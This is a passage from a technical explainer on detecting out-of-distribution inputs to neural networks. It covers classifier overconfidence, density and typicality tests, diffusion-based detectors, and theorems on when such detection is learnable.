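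Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so no image can be infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested the idea in practice by multiplying random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident about them. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images. Radial basis function networks, an older design, do not behave this way. Their logits depend on distances to the training cases, and Hein and colleagues proved that their probabilities become nearly equal far from all training cases. The theorem about ReLU networks does not cover transformers, the design behind most large current models, because transformers are not piecewise linear.

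The pixels in an airplane photograph have ordinary values, and the photograph may be close to the training images in every respect that the network measures.

### Uncertain, unusual and foreign

Li and colleagues argue that existing detectors measure the wrong quantity. Softmax and energy scores measure how clearly the network favors one label, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the network's representation of the input is. Detecting foreign inputs requires the probability that an input came from a different source than the training data. That probability can be high when both kinds of measure look normal and low when both look alarming.

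The network may give similar scores to both classes for an ordinary photograph of a cat and a dog together. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from more than one class. When Li and colleagues used scores based on logits to tell such pictures from foreign ones, the scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The opposite error occurs when an input from outside the known classes happens to have the features that separate them. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and gave it pictures of dogs. It confidently classified many dogs as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. A larger ImageNet network gave such high confidence to pictures of striped textures that detecting them as outside its classes was close to guessing.

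Mahalanobis distance can also fail. In the experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, it gave an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs. The network had trained successfully, classifying 95% of ordinary test images correctly, but it could separate its three classes without learning the difference between a cat and a dog.

Networks trained on 1,000 classes also miss many foreign images, even though they have to learn many more distinctions than networks with two or three classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on three foreign datasets: textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes from a larger version of ImageNet outside the usual 1,000. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the largest softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of foreign images (the FPR@95). Energy and two other scores based on logits also averaged over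 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax missed 83% of foreign images with the small network ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which had learned from images collected across the internet.

### Information that a detector cannot find

When a detector misses a foreign image, the representation may lack the necessary information, or the detector may fail to use it. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues used labeled examples of both ordinary and foreign representations to train an "oracle", a linear classifier that distinguishes the two. A real detector would not have the foreign examples. The researchers treat the oracle's remaining error, measured as 1 − AUROC, as irreducible for any detector that uses the same representation.

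Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, which means an AUROC below 0.95. Calling this error "irreducible" is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate cases that a linear one cannot. The oracle also used only the last representation before the logits, while Lee and colleagues had improved detection by using earlier layers.

Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant directions in the representation. When Li and colleagues selected the directions that best separated ordinary from foreign images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one of the networks, directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on plants and animals. A developer who does not know what foreign images will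 look like therefore cannot choose the right directions in advance.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap. The study measured how a network's representation of an input changed when parts of the network were switched off. A linear classifier given labeled foreign examples separated ordinary from foreign inputs in all 19 settings, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without such examples performed as well. In the hardest case, posts about Mac hardware, these detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier scored 0.88.

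The same study shows how a faulty test can make a detector look much worse than it is. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test counted memos as foreign although the network had trained on them, so the detector lost points for correctly rating them as ordinary. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. This error does not seem to explain the usual results. A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is known to be difficult.

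### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

A single network can be confidently wrong about a foreign input, but several networks might disagree about it. This is the idea behind an *ensemble*, a group of networks that developers train separately on the same task. Bayesian methods do something similar by considering a whole distribution of possible network weights. Suppose that two networks each give "cat" a probability of 50%. They agree that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, their average is again 50%, but now the uncertainty is about which network is right. Researchers call uncertainty within the case *aleatoric* and uncertainty about the model *epistemic*. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are,

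H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement.

The last term measures epistemic uncertainty, and many researchers have proposed it as a sign that an input is foreign.

This approach does reduce overconfidence far from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that it is enough to treat the weights of the last layer as uncertain. For two classes, let m be the average gap between the logits and v its variance. The confidence is then approximately

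σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

In the earlier example, m = 2. If v = 1, the confidence is 84%. Five times farther out, m is 10 and v is 25, because variance grows with the square of the distance. The confidence is then 95%, compared with 99.995% for the ordinary network. However far the input moves, the confidence never exceeds about 96%.

A limit of 96% is still high for an input unlike anything in the training sample. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) therefore proposed a model whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data. The denominator in the formula then grows faster than m, so the confidence approaches 50% far from the data.

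Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty measures how much remains to be learned about the labels. With an unlimited supply of cat and dog pictures, the network's weights would become known exactly and the epistemic uncertainty would disappear. An airplane would still be as different from the training pictures as before, so epistemic uncertainty cannot measure that difference.

In the formula, 100 times as much training data would make the variance v roughly 100 times smaller. Five times farther out, v would be 0.25 instead of 25, and the confidence would be 99.993%, almost as high as without the Bayesian correction. Li and colleagues found the same trend when they applied Kristiadi's last-layer method to a network for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of the ordinary network.

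The argument assumes that the ordinary data can determine all the weights. If a weight affects a network's output only when the picture shows wings, no number of cat and dog pictures would determine it, so separately trained networks could keep disagreeing about airplanes. In the previous section's experiment with 50 ImageNet networks, disagreement was about twice as common on photographs of objects in unusual settings. But the networks may also share an error, for example if they have all learned that pointed shapes mean "cat".

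### Training on foreign examples

If the training sample contains no information about foreign inputs, developers can add some. In *outlier exposure*, they collect pictures outside the known classes and train the network to give every label the same probability on them. For K classes, the training loss becomes

average of −log p_y(x) on ordinary images + α × average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′) on outliers,

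where α determines how much the outliers count. For a cat-and-dog network, the second term is smallest when both probabilities are 50%.

Liu and colleagues continued training their CIFAR-10 network with a large collection of web images as outliers. The average FPR@95 was 33% with energy alone. Outlier exposure reduced it to 8.5%, and a version that pushed up the energy of outliers reduced it to 3.3%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same.

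How much outlier training improves detection depends on which outliers the developers choose. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on random noise and on versions of the noise altered to raise its confidence the most. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of house-number images wrongly accepted fell from 78% to 12%. For CIFAR-100, which contains ordinary photographs of other objects, the share stayed at about 71%. Li and colleagues used photographs as outliers and found that detection improved for most foreign datasets, but not for handwritten digits.

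In their experiment, outlier exposure also made the network less accurate on ordinary images. Accuracy fell further, by more than 10%, on images of known classes under new conditions, such as blur, noise or a different source. Training had made the network uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar pictures, including some that it could otherwise have classified correctly. Liu and colleagues used different outliers and started from an already trained network, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. But a shop or hospital that expects its cameras to change should test for this loss before adopting the method.

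Developers can also add a class called "other". Li and colleagues trained a network with the classes "keyboard", "porcupine" and "other", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". They then tested it on the rest of CIFAR-100. The network recognized bottles and cans as "other", probably because they resemble cups. It was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Hodge and colleagues report that detectors with labeled foreign examples tend to do better than those without, as long as the examples are complete and relevant. That condition is difficult to meet when any image could turn up. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) points out that there can be infinitely many kinds of foreign image. The approach is more promising where only a limited range of foreign images is likely. A supermarket could photograph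 hands, shopping bags and an empty plate for its scale, and add persimmons once customers started buying them. With Lee and colleagues' method, the shop could also add persimmons as a new class without retraining the network, by computing their average representation and updating Σ.

### Larger networks and broader training

A network might keep more of the relevant information if its training covered more than the classes it has to recognize. Li and colleagues agree that this helps. They compared 54 ImageNet models and found that more accurate models were generally better at detecting foreign images. Among models above about 75% accuracy, those first trained on the larger version of ImageNet were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. But ImageNet-OOD comes from that same larger collection, so these models had already seen the "foreign" classes during pretraining.

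Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, are more optimistic. They used DINOv3, a family of large image networks trained without class labels, and did not adjust them to the task. The table gives the AUROC of the simpler of the two detectors they compared, a version of Mahalanobis distance with one average for all ordinary images instead of one per class. In the first column of results, the ordinary images came from CIFAR-10, and in the other two from 200 classes of ImageNet. SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of foreign images that resemble ImageNet classes.

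| DINOv3 network | CIFAR-100 | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Earlier methods in their comparison, which also worked without class labels, reached at most 0.83 on CIFAR-100. Barkley and colleagues designed the second detector themselves. It is more elaborate and examines the local shape of the data distribution. On the two harder datasets, the average difference between the detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small network to 0.005 with the large one, so the choice between them hardly mattered when the representation was good enough.

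Results for text were similar but less uniform. On requests to a digital assistant that fell outside its known tasks, AUROC was 0.791 with the older language model BERT and 0.903 with the largest Qwen3 model tested. On a second test, with movie reviews as the ordinary texts, BERT did slightly better, at 0.965 against 0.951 for the Qwen3 model.

These results weaken the case against detectors that use a network's representation, but they are compatible with most of Li and colleagues' argument, which is strongest for a network trained only to separate the known classes. DINOv3's training was not limited to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so it could have led the network to represent the differences between a truck and a bus, and it may have included many pictures of buses. The tests show that a detector can detect objects outside the current task, but they are weaker evidence about objects that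 were also rare or absent in pretraining. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many images, as happened on the 655 ImageNet pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected.

The choice of score still matters for smaller networks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores and found that none was best overall. On convolutional networks, scores based on logits, including energy, did best when the foreign images were similar to the training images, and scores based on the geometry of the representation did better when they were less similar. Other scores did best on transformers. But for finding errors on ordinary images, scores based on softmax probabilities were best on both kinds of network, as one would expect if those probabilities mainly measure uncertainty about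 the label.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a network by measuring its representation of the training data. When they moved from one convolutional design to another, their predicted shortlist included a score that came much closer to the best one than any fixed choice did. But on 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. So developers still need foreign test cases to choose a detector with much confidence, and their choice may not suit the foreign cases they meet later.

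### Foreign texts with the same task

All these tests count a foreign input that passes as an error by the detector. The classifier may or may not also get that input wrong, and Li and colleagues' experiment with language shows why this distinction matters. They used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI collection to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is playing a violin on stage" implies "A woman is making music". BART was right on 96.3% of ordinary test pairs.

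One of the foreign datasets, SNLI, contains sentence pairs based on image captions. The threshold lets 95% of ordinary pairs pass, and between 95% and 96% of the SNLI pairs also passed, depending on the score, so at that threshold the detectors were no better than chance at recognizing them. But SNLI has the same task and the same three answers as Multi-NLI, and a model can answer the violin example correctly whether the sentence comes from a caption or a novel. Letting such a pair pass is a mistake only if the change of source makes BART's answer less reliable, which FPR@95 does not measure.

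The other foreign dataset, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. The task is to decide whether the sentence answers the question. BART's three labels do not fit this task. For example, a sentence that does not say when a bridge was built does not contradict the question "When was the bridge built?" A warning would be useful here, but most pairs passed again. The share was between 83% and 88% in Li and colleagues' detailed results, but above 92% in their main text.

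The airplane is like the second dataset, because neither "cat" nor "dog" can be right, so every airplane the detector misses leads to an error. The captions are more like a familiar cat photographed with a new camera. Li and colleagues recommend that developers decide whether a system should detect such changes or cope with them. If BART answers caption pairs as accurately as other pairs, a detector that flagged every caption pair would lower FPR@95 from 95% to zero, but its only practical effect would be to send thousands of mostly correct answers to a person for checking.

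## House numbers and the problem of learning what is normal

A *generative model* has a broader task than a cat-and-dog classifier. It assigns a probability density p(x) to every possible input x, and training raises the density of the inputs in the training sample. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed training such a model alongside a classifier and rejecting any input with a low density. Many researchers came to consider this a reliable way to detect inputs unlike the training data. In 2018 researchers found that several leading models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

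### A higher density for house numbers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Glow converts a picture x into an equally long list of numbers, z = f(x), by steps that can also run in reverse. Training adjusts f until the lists resemble draws from a normal distribution. The density of a picture then follows from the rule for changing variables:

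log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the log density of the list. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches the space around x.

The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the picture. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Ordinary test pictures | Foreign pictures |
|---|---|---|
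| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value means that an average picture of a house number had about 2^3,302 times the density of an average photograph. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd pictures could not explain the result. A detector that rejected low densities would have rejected photographs before house numbers.

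The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts a picture pixel by pixel, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture and reconstructs it. Glow also gave house numbers a higher density than celebrity faces after training on the faces. But when Glow trained on house numbers, it gave photographs a lower density, as Bishop's proposal requires.

### Pictures that vary less

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term. The other term was slightly lower for house numbers, as expected, but the volume term more than offset this. So they built a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every picture, but house numbers still got the higher density. Averaging five separately trained models changed almost nothing, and stopping earlier would not have helped, because the gap was there throughout training.

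Their own explanation concerns how much the pictures vary. The average photograph and the average house number have similar pixel values, but house numbers stay closer to that average. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated log p(x) around the average picture by its slope and curvature. For the version with a constant volume term, the average log density of house numbers minus that of photographs comes to roughly

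(1 / 2σ²) (12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²).

Here σ² is the variance of the normal distribution for z, and the three a's depend on the weights the network has learned. The number 12.3 is the difference between the variance of the photographs and that of the house numbers in one color channel, summed over all pixel positions (61.9 − 49.6). The other two channels give 6.5 and 14.5. Since squares cannot be negative, the formula predicts a higher density for house numbers whatever the network learns. The researchers say the collection of house numbers "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

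They acknowledge that the approximation is crude, and it covers only the simplified model. But it also predicts the effect of changing the pictures. Pulling pixel values toward medium gray reduces their variance, and this raised the density of both photographs and house numbers. Pictures of a single uniform color had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. After training on ImageNet, whose pixel values vary most, Glow gave a modestly higher density to CIFAR pictures, which vary less, and a much higher one to house numbers, which vary least.

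Joan Serrà and colleagues attributed the effect to the simplicity of the foreign pictures. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that the design of reversible networks like Glow biases them toward learning correlations between neighboring pixels rather than what a picture shows.

### Where samples from a distribution lie

A perfect model of the ordinary distribution could have the same problem. In a normal distribution with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the density at distance r from the center is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so the center is the densest point. But r² is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1 each, so samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the center, with 95% between 30.2 and 33.0. The density at the center is e^500, or about 10^217, times the density at a distance of √1,000.

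Samples almost never fall near the center because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^999, and that volume times the density peaks at r = √999.

If foreign inputs have the same center but a standard deviation of 0.8 in each coordinate, they lie about 25.3 from the center, where the ordinary density is e^180 times as high as at 31.6. A detector that flagged inputs with low density would rank practically every foreign input as more ordinary than every ordinary one, with an AUROC close to 0. The house numbers were in a similar position.

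*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, therefore recommends checking whether an input lies in the model's *typical set*, the region where its samples actually fall. If H is the average of −log p(x) over ordinary inputs, the test accepts x when

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some tolerance ε. A density that is too high now counts against an input just as one that is too low does. The test would flag the center of the normal distribution, and it succeeded in many of the cases where plain density had failed. However, its performance on the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one generative model to another.

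Li and colleagues object that the test still depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. In the 1,000-dimensional example it measures distance from the center, but it could equally measure the average of the coordinates, which for ordinary samples is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.032. The center looks ordinary by that measure. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is exactly √1,000 from the center, so the typicality test accepts it, but its average is more than 31 standard deviations above 0.

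Lily Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that every score of this kind has blind spots, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* restates and extends their result. If different inputs can have the same score, making some of them more common at the expense of others with the same score creates a foreign distribution without changing the distribution of scores. The detector then flags foreign inputs exactly as often as ordinary ones. For the distance score, keeping only the samples whose first coordinate is positive is enough. The paper's remedy is to combine several measurements, which leaves fewer blind spots, but the argument still applies whenever two different inputs can match on every measurement. The theorem proves only that such foreign inputs are possible, and a given hospital or shop might never meet them.

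### Density depends on the units

Suppose the logarithm of an apple's weight in grams follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. If the program records the logarithm, the density is highest at 5 (148 grams) and lower at 4.75 (116 grams). If it records grams, we divide the density by the weight, which gives 0.0054 per gram at 148 grams and 0.0061 at 116. Judged by density, the 116-gram apple is the more unusual one on the logarithmic scale and the less unusual one in grams, even though both measurements contain the same information.

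In general, if y = g(x), the new density is p(x) / |g′(x)|, and a suitable choice of g can produce almost any ranking. If the program records, for each apple, the share of apples lighter than it, the density is 1 everywhere and cannot be used to rank the apples.

Digital pictures have a finite number of possible values, and recoding them one to one leaves their probabilities unchanged. But how unusual a picture seems still depends on how finely a model divides its inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half of the pictures show dogs, half show cats, and all breeds of a species are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would treat every dog as 100 times as unusual as a cat. A model that only distinguished dogs from cats would be better for detecting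 horses.

### The unknown half of the ratio

What a detector needs is the probability that an input is foreign. If π is the share of foreign inputs, Bayes' rule gives

P(foreign | x) = π p(x | foreign) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of all inputs, ordinary and foreign together. A change of units divides the top and bottom by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A generative model supplies the ordinary part of p(x). The training sample contains no foreign inputs, so it cannot supply p(x | foreign).

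Ranking inputs by low density is the right method if p(x | foreign) is constant, meaning that foreign inputs are spread evenly over every image the camera could record. An image drawn from that distribution would almost always look like random noise, and images of house numbers do not.

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which ordinary and foreign inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. The foreign density divided by the ordinary one is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so the best detector flags large values of x. Its AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs ranks by distance from 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is only 0.855. A model that wrongly places the ordinary mean at −1 reaches 0.919, and moving the mean farther left brings the AUROC closer to the best possible value. But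 if the foreign inputs had been centered on −2, the model with its mean at −1 would have been no better than guessing.

The researchers found the same conflict in real networks. The Mahalanobis detector is in effect a density model of a network's representation, with one normal distribution per class. As they gradually replaced its estimated covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the detector fitted ordinary ImageNet pictures worse and worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. They also trained reversible networks of different sizes on celebrity faces. The networks with the worst fit were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures, but past a certain point, networks with a better fit had a lower AUROC.

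### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, a newer kind of generative model, are trained to remove noise that developers have added to pictures. A network should do this best on the kinds of pictures it trained on, so the error left after it restores a noisy picture is a natural score for detecting foreign inputs. Li and colleagues tested this score with the Diffusion Transformer, a large model trained on ImageNet. The score detected foreign plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which the model often restored accurately although it had never trained on that collection.

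Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain how foreign pictures can get the lower error. They compare two ideal denoisers, one for ordinary and one for foreign pictures, and prove that

foreign error − ordinary error = difference in difficulty + mismatch.

Each kind of picture has its own ideal denoiser. The difference in difficulty is the foreign denoiser's error on foreign pictures minus the ordinary denoiser's error on ordinary pictures. The mismatch is the extra error from using the ordinary denoiser on foreign pictures instead of the foreign one, and it is never negative.

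In an example with single numbers, ordinary values have mean 0 and variance 1, foreign values have mean 0 and variance 0.25, and the noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser for ordinary values multiplies the noisy value by 0.5 and leaves an average squared error of 0.5. The ideal denoiser for foreign values multiplies by 0.2 and leaves an error of 0.2. Using the ordinary denoiser on foreign values adds a mismatch of 0.1125, for a total of 0.3125, which is still less than 0.5. Foreign values are easier to restore because they stay closer to the average.

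When Javid and colleagues estimated these terms for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the difference in difficulty between house numbers and photographs. Eight years after the original finding, a detector based on this error alone still rated house numbers as more ordinary than photographs.

DUO, the detector the paper proposes, also measures how strongly the numbers inside the network respond to small changes in the noisy picture. The paper compares DUO with 12 other detectors on 12 pairs of datasets. The table shows the AUROC for some of these comparisons, with the ordinary dataset first in each pair.

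| Detector | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, faces | House numbers, faces | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density from a diffusion model | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.484 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.994 | 0.701 |
| DiffPath | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.887 | 0.328 | 0.784 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 | 0.996 | 0.897 |

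Serrà's correction for the simplicity of a picture did not improve the diffusion model's density score, which averaged 0.576 with the correction. DUO nearly solves the original problem without using any foreign pictures for tuning, but it is hardly better than guessing when CIFAR-100 is ordinary and celebrity faces are foreign. DiffPath, which follows the path a picture takes as the model turns it into noise, does well on that pair but worse than guessing when house numbers are ordinary and faces are foreign.

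DUO also assumes that real foreign pictures affect the network in a similar way to ordinary pictures that have been rotated or flipped. Javid and colleagues used these altered pictures to decide which layer of the network to measure, choosing the one that responded most clearly. This works to the extent that the assumption holds.

### Two impossibility theorems

None of these detectors is best on every pair. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether a universal detector could exist. In their setting, ordinary cases come from a distribution D_I with labels 1 to K, and foreign cases come from D_O and should all get the label K + 1. New cases come from the mixture

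D = (1 − π) D_I + π D_O.

A learning algorithm A receives a sample S of n labeled cases from D_I and nothing from D_O. It returns a rule A(S) from a set of rules H, such as everything that a network of a given design can compute. Let R_D(h) be the average loss of rule h on the mixture. Detection is *learnable* over a collection of possible worlds if some algorithm satisfies

E[R_D(A(S))] − inf R_D(h) ≤ ε(n) for every D in the collection,

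where the infimum is over all h in H and ε(n) shrinks to 0 as n grows. In other words, with enough ordinary cases the algorithm must come close to the best available rule, whichever of the worlds it is in.

Their first theorem is that detection is not learnable over the collection of all possible worlds for any H that contains at least two rules that flag different inputs. The reason is that ordinary and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose that 10% of ordinary fruit and 40% of unknown fruit produce the same photograph. If one weighing in ten involves unknown fruit, flagging that photograph is a mistake in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of weighings and accepting it is a mistake in 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, so the scale should accept it. If half of the weighings involve unknown fruit, the figures are 5% and 20%, and the scale should flag it. The training sample is the same in both worlds, as with the X-rays from two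 hospitals, so the algorithm cannot use it to choose the right rule.

One might hope to avoid this by assuming that no input can come from both distributions, so that their supports do not overlap:

supp D_I ∩ supp D_O = ∅.

By the second theorem, detection is still not learnable over all such worlds if, for every input, H contains a rule that flags it, there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept, and H has a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. It is generally finite for a network of fixed size. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a large enough sample will lead to a good rule. Here it is an obstacle, because rules of limited flexibility cannot follow every possible border between ordinary and foreign inputs.

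Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for AUROC, so choosing a better threshold would not remove the difficulty. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. With fully connected networks and no overlap between ordinary and foreign cases, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are 256^3,072, or about 10^7,398, possible pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the result offers little practical reassurance. When the ordinary distribution is known to be one of a finite number, detection is learnable if each of those distributions has a single rule that is nearly the best both for its ordinary cases and for every kind of foreign case that could occur with them.

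The theorems concern the worst case, so they do not imply that a detector will fail on house numbers or any other particular collection, and DUO's 0.986 is consistent with them. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and that different situations need different detectors.

### A known gap

The second theorem leaves open whether more flexible rules would solve the problem. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) allowed every possible rule. They also relaxed the definition of learning by letting the required sample size depend on the distribution, so it need not be fixed in advance. Even so, they proved that ruling out overlap is not enough to guarantee learning, which disproved a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang's paper.

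Suppose an incubator's temperature sensor read 36.1, 36.8 and 37.4 degrees while the incubator was working properly, and the next reading is 36.5. A working incubator might produce this value, or it might be the one value that a particular fault produces. Both possibilities fit the three earlier readings, and in both, working and faulty incubators never produce the same value. More readings would narrow the gaps between them, but a fault could always produce a value in one of the remaining gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share α of new cases is foreign, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in all worlds without overlap between normal and foreign cases. For α = 10% this limit is 9%, compared with an error rate of 10% for a program that accepts everything.

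The situation is much better if there is a known gap between ordinary and foreign values. Suppose the incubator's manufacturer knows that every fault shifts the reading more than 0.5 degrees away from anything a working incubator can produce. In symbols,

dist(supp D_I, supp D_O) > τ, with τ = 0.5.

No foreign reading can then lie within 0.5 degrees of a training value, so the program can safely accept three intervals:

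- 35.6 to 36.6, around 36.1
- 36.3 to 37.3, around 36.8
- 36.9 to 37.9, around 37.4

They overlap, so the program accepts everything from 35.6 to 37.9 and flags the rest. It flags 38.0, which might be a reading from a working incubator, and such false alarms become rarer as the program collects more readings. But as long as the assumption holds, it never accepts a foreign reading. Such a guarantee about each case is rare in this field, but it covers only where the reading came from, not whether a classifier would interpret it correctly.

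The gap cannot be inferred from the readings. The distances between them, 0.7 and 0.6 degrees, show how ordinary values are spread, but τ is a distance to foreign values, and the sample contains none. If the manufacturer had specified a gap of 0.3 degrees, the same procedure would accept 35.8 to 36.4 and 36.5 to 37.7. It would flag 36.45, which the first version accepted, and the data give no reason to prefer either version. If the program uses 0.5 when the true gap is 0.2, it will accept a reading of 37.7 produced by a fault.

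Under the relaxed definition, a known gap is always enough. The developers can keep collecting readings until almost all new ordinary readings fall inside the accepted region. To know in advance how many readings they will need, they must also know a limit on how far apart two ordinary values can be.

### Many dimensions, smooth densities and convex regions

The number of training cases needed grows very quickly with the number of features. Suppose the readings of a working incubator are spread evenly between 35.5 and 38.0 degrees, and a new reading counts as close to a training value if it is within 0.5 degrees. Each training value then covers at most 1 degree, or 40% of the range, so three well-placed values are enough to cover it. Now suppose a machine has ten independent sensors of this kind, and a new case counts as close to an old one only if every sensor is within 0.5 degrees. Each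 training case then covers at most 0.4^10 of the ordinary region, or about one part in 9,500. To accept 95% of ordinary cases, the program needs more than 9,000 training cases, even if they are perfectly placed. With 20 sensors it needs more than 86 million, and with 100 sensors about 6 × 10^39. For comparison, a small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values.

Real pictures are spread unevenly over all possible pixel values, so these figures overstate the problem for them. But to take advantage of this, a program would have to be told, or learn, where the pictures are concentrated.

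A smooth density can take the place of a known gap. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that there is no overlap and that the ordinary density f satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^γ

for known constants C and γ. Take C = 1 and γ = 1, and suppose that the density at some reading is 0.3. The density cannot fall to zero within 0.3 degrees of that reading, so every value in this range is a possible ordinary reading and therefore, without overlap, not a foreign one. The program can estimate the density from its sample and accept the regions where it is clearly above zero. Density is useful here in a way that it was not for the house numbers, because the assumption of no overlap rules out foreign inputs in dense regions. If it is the foreign density that is smooth, there can be few foreign cases very close to ordinary ones, and small intervals around the training values work. In both versions, the constants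 have to come from outside the data, just as the gap did.

They also studied convex ordinary regions, where every point between two ordinary points is also ordinary. On a line, the program can accept everything between its lowest and highest training values. In two or more dimensions, this approach can fail if most ordinary cases lie exactly on the region's boundary, such as the rim of a disk. The region spanned by a finite number of points on the rim misses almost all of the rim. The table summarizes the results for two or more dimensions.

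| Known about ordinary and foreign cases | Learnable with enough data | Sample size can be fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | If the ordinary region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, smooth density with known constants | Yes | If the ordinary region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, convex ordinary region | No | No |
| The same, with ordinary cases that have a density | Yes | No |

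A "no" means no method works in every world that fits the description, but one may still work in many of them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work well because common test datasets have convenient properties, such as a gap, and because nobody chooses the foreign cases to be as difficult as possible.

Many detectors look for the gap in a network's learned representation, which has far fewer dimensions than the picture. A suitable network may well place foreign pictures at a distance from ordinary ones. But the developers then have to know that the representation has a gap and how wide it is. In Li and colleagues' network for airplanes, cats and trucks, a program that accepted everything within even a small distance of the training cats would have accepted many of the dogs.

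## A 95 percent guarantee and the single patient

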